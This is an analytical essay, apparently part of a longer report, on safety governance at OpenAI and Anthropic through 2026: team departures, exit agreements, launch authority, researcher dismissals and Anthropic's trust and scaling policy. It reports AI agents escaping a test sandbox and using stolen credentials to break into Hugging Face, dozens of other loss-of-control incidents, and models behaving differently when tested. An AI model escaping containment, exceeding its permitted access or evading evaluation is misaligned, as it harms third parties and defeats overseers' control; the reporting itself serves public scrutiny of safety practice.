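OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members that it would reassign them within the company. Kokotajlo said some moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever started the company Safe Superintelligence. In a joint reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities", and they put more weight on testing the models under development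 than on theories about future ones.

By Kokotajlo's count, only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still at OpenAI by August 2024. He told Goldman that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". The change of direction can also be defended. Researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun think AGI is decades away and the fear of it is overblown, and on their view a company does more good by making its current products safe. But OpenAI could not easily use this defence, because less than a year earlier it had said the problem was urgent and unsolved.

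### The exit agreements

In the same week of May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused would forfeit their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, and those who signed and later broke the terms could lose it too. For many, this equity was most of what they had earned at OpenAI. The practice went back to at least 2019, according to Obsolete, and became public because Kokotajlo refused to sign and then talked to Vox.

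Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and invited worried former employees to contact him. Later that month the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

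The withdrawal was quick and apparently complete, which is to OpenAI's credit. However, a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared for their jobs, their vested equity or both. Outsiders therefore cannot treat the silence of people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 as a sign of satisfaction. For at least five years, the company had made it very expensive for former employees to report a danger in public, though a just culture should not penalize such reports.

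### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

By 2024 Brundage led the AGI Readiness team, which advised the executives and the board on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world could cope with the technology the company was building. When he resigned in October 2024, he also announced that the team would close. Its economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the other members joined various teams.

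Brundage concluded that no frontier developer, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and neither was the rest of the world. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right about that, they disbanded the team studying readiness even though they agreed that OpenAI was not ready. Brundage was not bitter, and said he wanted more independence, found the company's limits on what he could publish too tight, and had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He also said he was excited to see OpenAI invest more in safety culture. Obsolete suggests that he may have been polite because he wanted cautious people to keep joining OpenAI and did not want to frighten them off.

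Brundage handed some of his projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building Mission Alignment, a team meant to help staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission. OpenAI announced the team in September 2024 and dissolved it in February 2026, describing the change as routine reorganisation. It moved the team's handful of members to other parts of the company and made Achiam "chief futurist". By August he had also left the company.

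### Preparedness

The Preparedness team had the most practical job of the four. OpenAI created it in October 2023 to find out whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or copy itself without human help. That December the company published the first version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which set out the team's duties and created a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company to prepare leaders and the board for safety decisions.

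The Preparedness team lost two leaders in less than a year. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, from Preparedness to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*) that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in spring 2025 to become, in his words, an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI announced neither change when it happened. A spokesperson said the company had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

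OpenAI re-established the post of head of preparedness early in 2026, hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to fill it. On 17 August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's own models attacked the software platform Hugging Face. The reported reason was "streamlining" ahead of the share offering (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). Altman had reportedly asked staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and the company's central goals. Nobody seems to have lost a job. Senior people in existing teams took over biological and cyber risk, and Scandinaro moved to the risks of AI that improves itself (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos*).

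OpenAI denied the Financial Times report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". This is close to the arrangement the newspaper had described, so the disagreement is mostly about whether three specialists who report to the same person count as a team. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

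Whether anyone still has the full-time job of looking at all the risks together matters more than which word is used. Constantin originally reported that no single team now did. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, lists a "Head of Preparedness" among the officials who can propose changes to it. The August denial did not mention one. Jain could be doing that job, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

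### Who can stop a launch now

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and removed the cap on investors' returns. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

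The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the procedure for an ordinary launch. It covers risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff test a new model in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has reached a "High" or a "Critical" level of capability. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

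The group then reads a second report, on the safeguards, and can recommend the launch, ask for more tests or find the safeguards insufficient. It should recommend a launch only if it is confident that the safeguards are enough. On paper, this puts the burden of proof on those who say a launch is safe, which NASA's managers failed to do before the Challenger launch.

But the group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. He can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Under the framework, the group is also asked to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible. The chief executive appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, so he could decline to reappoint an adviser who annoys him.

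The Safety and Security Committee sits above him. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 after dissolving Superalignment. Altman was one of its first members, but by September he had left and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined OpenAI's board in August, was chairman. It is now a committee of the Foundation's board. It can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. Under the 2025 settlement, the committee can also halt a release even when the framework would allow it. Kolter has declined to say whether it has ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

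Either the chief executive or the Foundation can stop a launch, while the advisory group can only make it embarrassing for them to go ahead. This arrangement is stronger than most companies have, but it has the same weaknesses that the 2023 board ran into. The committee depends on the company's managers for much of what it knows, and a board that overrules a popular chief executive could face another revolt. Staff and investors would also have more to lose, because the August 2026 valuation was about ten times that of the 2023 share sale.

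Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. The company would have to announce the change, show that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

### Does safety gain influence when it joins research?

In July 2026, shortly before the reported end of Preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

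Chen's argument is worth considering. A separate team usually first sees a model when it is nearly finished. The team can then let the launch go ahead or object, which is very disruptive and keeps the whole company waiting. Researchers who help train the model can fix a problem months earlier, when the fix is easy and embarrasses nobody. The history of Superalignment supports Chen up to a point, since that team had its own name, its own leaders and a public pledge, but still could not get the chips it needed.

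Critics reply that a safety group inside the research organisation answers to people whose main task is to produce better models. An independent safety unit of the kind the IAEA recommends would avoid this. Spreading safety work across several teams, as OpenAI had done with preparedness by April 2025, can also leave no one responsible for it. A former employee told Obsolete that month that even from inside the company it was hard to know what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was responsible.

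There were also signs that month that OpenAI was cutting back safety work to move faster. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 model without a safety report. OpenAI said that its practices were still rigorous and that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the new framework but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained for risky fields such as bioengineering.

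The dispute is hard to settle from outside because OpenAI would rarely block a launch whether its safety staff fixed problems early or had no power. A scarcity of blocked launches is therefore no evidence for Chen or for his critics. The useful cases are those in which safety work visibly delayed something the company wanted.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on hold. Glaese said that staff could not continue their training runs until these met the new safety requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring carried a computing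 overhead of about 20%. An executive in charge of both research and safety was delaying research for safety reasons, which fits the company's argument. But OpenAI's models had just broken into another firm's systems, and almost any management would have slowed down after that, however it was organised.

The other case is better evidence because it began with a test result. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded this the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and that work was still paused eleven days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Here the framework seems to have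 worked as intended, although the attack was only weeks old and OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework. The rewrite was expected, since the second version had said that an update would come before any model reached Critical, but it came late.

A pause of that size in a calm month, at the request of safety staff and with a rival about to launch, would be much stronger evidence. So would figures on how much computing power safety research receives and on whether experienced safety staff stay under the new arrangement. The most direct evidence would be a yearly count of how often the Safety Advisory Group advised against a launch and how often the chief executive went ahead anyway. OpenAI could publish this count, since it says that it documents the group's decisions and lets employees ask for summaries.

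## OpenAI in autumn 2026: a resignation and three dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two AI models, one unreleased, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models ran as agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods. Associated Press (2026) reported that a swarm of these agents got out and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get information for their task. About 700 agents took part over some two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

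OpenAI let two outside groups examine its internal records of the attack: METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. OpenAI also began reviewing what its agents had done elsewhere and notifying the organisations they had affected, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR published a detailed report in late August. A company that cared only about its reputation would have had good reason to keep METR out, so letting it in is meaningful evidence that OpenAI cared about more than that. The evidence would be stronger if Hugging Face had not already known about the attack.

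OpenAI later told the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these cases were probably much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI discovered most of them only by searching its records after July, its monitoring was poor. If staff knew at the time and carried on testing, the pattern is closer to what happened at NASA with the burnt O-rings, where each failure that didn't end in disaster made the next one seem more normal.

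Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleged that the company had ignored or missed signs of agents escaping before the July attack, while assuring the public that it ran its tests under strict controls, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the charge about culture, because the whole industry could have the same weakness.

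No court has ruled on the allegations. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company valued at $852 billion. The injunctions Bonta wants could matter far more, because a judge could use them to change how OpenAI runs its tests.

### David Robinson's argument

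David Robinson had made a similar claim about OpenAI's culture six weeks before Bonta, after resigning from the company's safety team. The Atlantic published his essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier launches.

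Robinson began by writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI calls its method iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear in use. Robinson told NPR that this worked well for chatbots (transcript in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

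A company that relies on trial and error will make errors from time to time, however talented its staff. If each major launch had a one in ten chance of a serious failure, to use an invented number, the chance of at least one over twelve launches would be about 72%. Robinson then argued that the damage from each failure grows with the system's capability. A chatbot that fails gives someone a bad answer, but an agent with hacking skills can break into other people's computers, as OpenAI's had just done. If the damage per failure rises tenfold, the company has to make failures ten times rarer to keep the expected harm the same. Robinson concluded that AI now needs "something much closer to perfection the first time", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

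Other industries already work to something like that standard. Robinson gave NPR the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The flight still lands safely because an airport has enough layers of checks to catch one person's mistake. As far as Robinson knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He blamed the company's mistakes on how quickly and flexibly its people work, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

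He thought new rules would not be enough, because OpenAI's people had succeeded by being extremely confident and had learned to rely on that confidence. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that this leads to a safety approach based on "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wanted humility instead, which he admitted does not come naturally to such people.

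Robinson's comparison with aviation is weaker than it looks, because airlines and nuclear operators didn't achieve near-perfection the first time either, but learned from crashes and meltdowns. The comparison still supports hiring their experts, who could teach an AI company what those industries learned about tired mechanics and missing backups. But nobody has yet learned the equivalent lessons about dangers specific to AI.

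Robinson seems to have seen this problem, because he also called for new science before anyone builds much more capable systems. Developers keep agents in a sandbox, a closed testing environment, but they are also training agents that are increasingly good at escaping. Once a model is better at escaping than its developers are at containing it, he argued, they have to rely on its goals to make it behave well. Making AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values is called alignment, and he thinks nobody knows how to do it. Tests can't establish whether a model is aligned, because models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and may behave differently when they do.

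### The dispute over iterative deployment

In a short reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company made sure its models didn't become more capable than it could "safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI had done both that summer and autumn, but the pauses came after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so they also fit Robinson's description of a company that fixes problems as they arise.

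Current and former colleagues gave fuller answers, several of which Zvi Mowshowitz collected in his newsletter, thezvi. Miles Brundage, who had led the AGI Readiness team until 2024, said that Robinson was right and that he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He thought it might briefly have made sense in the days of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told him not to regret it, calling iterative deployment "a massive success". Roon wrote that if AI had now become too dangerous to scale much further, people would have learned this thanks to iterative deployment.

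Roon's defence has merit. Nobody predicted the Hugging Face attack confidently enough to stop it, and many people in the industry took the danger more seriously after it happened. But learning from failures works only while they are small enough to recover from and similar enough to the big ones for people to learn the right lesson. Roon could point to past failures that met both conditions. Robinson argues that failures will soon be too big to recover from.

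Brundage then narrowed his position. He wrote that a company should learn from experience what it can't learn any other way, but should not release products with known flaws when doing so speeds up shipping and teaches it nothing. He had come to think that the term gave people a licence to be sloppy. This version is more useful for judging a company because one can check, in each case, whether OpenAI already knew about the flaw and what it expected to learn.

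The harm in the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test, not from customers' use of a product, so a company that released its products very cautiously could still have had the same accident. Robinson's criticism therefore matters most if trial and error had become a habit in the laboratory as well as a launch policy. Brundage's complaint about known flaws also applies to the laboratory if staff knew about earlier escapes and kept testing with the same weak containment.

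Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" and agreed that AI had not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. He described Robinson as sober and thoughtful, and said he had not arrived at OpenAI with fixed opinions about existential risk. But Achiam said that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough for the latest models, and Robinson had likewise called the need for outside expertise new. Mowshowitz disagreed with both on this point, arguing that preparing for dangerous systems takes time and that a company that waits until it needs a safety culture will get one too late.

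Mowshowitz also thought that Robinson's remedy fell short of what superintelligent AI would require. He called Robinson's worries mundane, which is not quite fair, because Robinson told NPR that loss of control worried him most, although he believed it was still some way off. Robinson's case doesn't depend on that risk, which may be why it appealed to people who are tired of arguments about extinction. Someone who thinks AI will never threaten humanity's survival can still want a company to stop its software from breaking into other companies' systems.

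### Three dismissals, by date

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the same week Robinson resigned. Tomek Korbak worked on monitorability, or how reliably people or other programs can detect bad intentions or conduct from a model's written reasoning and actions. He had also been the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also taken part in that investigation and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

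Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a paper together, with researchers from across the industry, that described the ability to monitor models' reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. Some time before the dismissals, the news site The Information reported that new model architectures might be harder to monitor, and rumours spread about who had leaked the story. The three deny leaking it.

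The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals, and other outlets were reporting it by the weekend of 3 October. The researchers gave their accounts on Thursday 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and said the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. According to him, the company didn't say what he had done wrong or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings about the loss of monitorability.

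Balesni wrote that someone on his exit call told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and said he never had. According to the Associated Press, he thought OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

Wang's case apparently involved an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter they published that day, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had permission to use the executive's account for recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to fix the problem.

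They addressed the letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. They wanted OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and feared that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. They also asked it not to pursue developments that would make models harder to monitor while safety depends on monitoring, and to set clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

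OpenAI's research leaders responded on Friday 9 October. They said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They would not give details, saying they generally keep employment matters private, but said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They added that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising such concerns and would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, according to the statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

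On policy, the two sides were close. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that monitorability mattered. The researchers quoted Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, as saying that monitorability was "fragile" and getting worse. OpenAI said that preserving it would require "an industry-wide commitment", including its own, but the researchers had asked for more. They wanted OpenAI and its rivals to refuse to go ahead with less monitorable systems. A company can sincerely support a joint commitment and still build such a system if its competitors won't sign.

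### Was this a just culture?

OpenAI's promise to forgive good-faith mistakes is the main principle of a just culture. The quarrel is over whether the company followed it here.

Wang's case is the easiest to judge if her account is complete. She made a slip, reported it at once, and had already tried to fix the cause. Punishing her for that would teach other employees to keep quiet about accidental access, which would make the company's secrets less safe. But OpenAI said the letter left something out, and did not specify whether the omission concerned her or one of the others.

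For Korbak and Balesni the main issue is whether a clear rule existed. OpenAI said its policies were clear. The researchers replied that nothing like the Hugging Face investigation had happened before, and that the company was writing the relevant policies while they worked. Balesni said he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. This means he shared some material with outsiders and judged for himself at least some of what was sensitive. He could have acted in good faith and still shared something OpenAI had reason to protect.

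The psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same in the same situation. If so, the fault lies mostly with the situation. Outsiders can't apply this test, because it depends on how other OpenAI staff spoke to METR that summer and whether any of them got into trouble for it. Outsiders also can't see what OpenAI's investigators found. The researchers mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say nobody at the company ever raised it with them. If they are right and the memo influenced the decision, it is hard to see how the investigation was thorough, since the investigators would have failed to ask the accused about it.

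All three worked on safety, and two had helped to investigate the company's worst accident. That looks suspicious, but we would expect much the same pattern if the company had done nothing wrong, because people who work with outside investigators handle more sensitive documents than most, and a leak inquiry would naturally start with them.

OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team and Izmailov had worked with it. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a safety document he had shown to three outside researchers for feedback. This is only his account, but it suggests that the line between consulting outsiders and leaking to them had been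 causing trouble at OpenAI for more than two years, which gave the company plenty of time to clarify it.

The effect of the dismissals on the remaining staff depends on what they believe happened, whatever OpenAI's investigators found. Wang warned them that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". She has an interest in saying so, and OpenAI can't easily rebut her without publishing private details about former employees. But it could have told its staff exactly what they may say to METR without mentioning the three dismissed employees.

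### What California law protects

California gives AI safety staff more protection than most places. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes all three researchers. A frontier developer may not punish such an employee for reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The act's threshold for catastrophic risk is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, and its definition includes a model evading its developer's control. An employee therefore doesn't have to believe that AI could cause human extinction, or show that the company broke any other law, to be protected.

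The act protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. That excludes METR, journalists and the public. Korbak's internal warnings about monitorability might therefore count as protected reports, but his conversations with METR would not, at least under this act. OpenAI could also argue that a gradual decline in monitorability is a research trend, too vague to be a specific danger.

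If one of the three sued and showed that a protected report had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A lawsuit could reveal much that outsiders can't now know, including how the company treated other employees who talked to METR. But it would be slow, and few people want to spend years in court against such a wealthy former employer.

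The act also requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation, and regularly pass the reports to their officers and directors. The nuclear industry relies on this sort of reporting, which lets directors hear bad news without depending on the chief executive's candour.

### What OpenAI had changed by November

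By October OpenAI said it had strengthened the safeguards on its research systems, according to IBTimes UK. On 9 November it introduced Control Room, which it describes on its *Safety* page as a new way to track and stop AI workloads. Nine days later it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which calls for separate controls at each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse after release. Covering research and internal use improves on a system built mainly around launches, since the July attack came from an internal test. Several layers of control are also roughly what Robinson meant by redundancy. It is not yet clear whether they will work when a deadline is close.

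On 16 November OpenAI also announced its first embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside the company. METR was one of the four groups it chose, so the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to drop METR has not come true so far.

Their request for clear rules on talking to outsiders got a more mixed answer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for discussions with employees, so staff who deal with the assessors no longer have to work out the limits for themselves, as Korbak says he did. But if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, one of the four groups, Apollo's assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report.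 OpenAI said assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. For now, an employee who suspects managers are ignoring a danger can't discuss it in substance with Apollo's assessors without the company finding out. The employee could still go to California's attorney general, but would have to be very worried to contact an office that is suing OpenAI.

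## Anthropic: a company founded on the danger, under commercial pressure

Anthropic's founders were researchers who worried about the safe development of AI and broke away from OpenAI in 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The company first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. They began trading at a price that valued it at about $2 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). All seven founders are still at the company, so they now have to apply their original reasoning under commercial pressure.

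### Why the founders build what they fear

The founders assumed that somebody would build very powerful AI whether or not they did. If so, a worried researcher who stays out doesn't stop it and leaves the decisions to people who worry less. A careful company at the frontier can study the most capable models, where new dangers should appear first, and it has more influence when governments and rivals settle on rules. It also has to sell products, because training these models costs billions of dollars.

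Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has argued that selling products and avoiding disaster go together. He told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the world needs the same thing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). His argument holds for dangers that customers would notice. A bank will pay more for a model that follows instructions, but it has little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

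The usual objection to the founders' theory is that one more competitor makes everyone hurry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless company that builds very powerful AI first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one has a 10% chance. If a careful company joins the race and has a one in three chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to about 17%. But if the added hurry raises both risks by a quarter, the overall risk is about 21%, slightly higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

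Nobody knows the real numbers, but Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling them shares, lends the objection some support. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. The company also concedes that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI".

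The seven founders' decision to start Anthropic is easier to defend because OpenAI and Google were already building frontier models in 2021 and would have continued without them. Being at the frontier also makes people more likely to listen to them, as happened in September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down. But OpenAI's founders had reasoned the same way about Google in 2015. Each group was probably right that the others wouldn't stop, and as a result more companies are in the race than if nobody had reasoned this way.

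### The founders' pledges and the public benefit duty

The belief that motivated Anthropic's seven founders in 2021 could fade as the company grows and its owners get rich. Anthropic has tried to prevent this with promises about money and unusual legal arrangements.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The shareholdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* are 241 to 245 million shares each, worth about $20 billion at the $83 offer price. A founder who fulfills the pledge would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. The company has also put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund.

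Giving away $16 billion, which is so far only a promise, would be good evidence that a founder is not mainly after personal wealth. It would be weaker evidence of caution, because someone who plans to spend a fortune on good causes also has a reason to want a larger one.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business has been since 2025. Anthropic's directors must weigh its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities to serve that purpose, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. The duty therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require it. On paper, this is weaker than OpenAI's rule that directors must consider only the mission when they decide a safety question.

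### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic mainly addresses the weakness of that duty through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), says the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The Trust's single special share lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The Trust also gets advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

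*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It can't dismiss the chief executive either, though it could replace its directors with people who would. To stop a launch, the trustees would have to learn of the danger, convince their directors or find new ones, and rely on those directors to overrule Amodei. They might manage this in a dispute lasting months, but probably not in the last week before a release.

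For much of 2026 the Trust did not have its majority on the board. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, loops writes. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, who were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and an investors' representative. Amodei breaks ties as chief executive, so he would have won if the board had split along those lines. The vacancy may have been an oversight, since Kreps probably left over a conflict of interest and good directors take time to find. But appointing directors is the Trust's main power, and it should not take more than four months to replace one.

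The trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees have some relevant experience, since Bernanke has managed a crisis and Stubbs advises the US government on national security. But none of the four made a career in AI safety, so they would depend on others to tell them when a test result was alarming, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

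Outsiders also could not check the Trust's full powers, so it is hard to give Anthropic much credit for it as a safeguard. Loops reported that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, or a separate voting agreement that might restrict which directors the Trust can choose.

### The promise to pause, in 2023 and 2026

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels, based on the ones laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stronger security and safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised that if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up, regardless of what its competitors were doing.

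Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In return, the new version added public roadmaps for safety work and regular risk reports.

The company's reason follows from its founding theory. If a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic takes the same position in its prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as saying that the company will not slow down on its own because slowing down is only worthwhile if the whole industry does it. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it made the unconditional promise.

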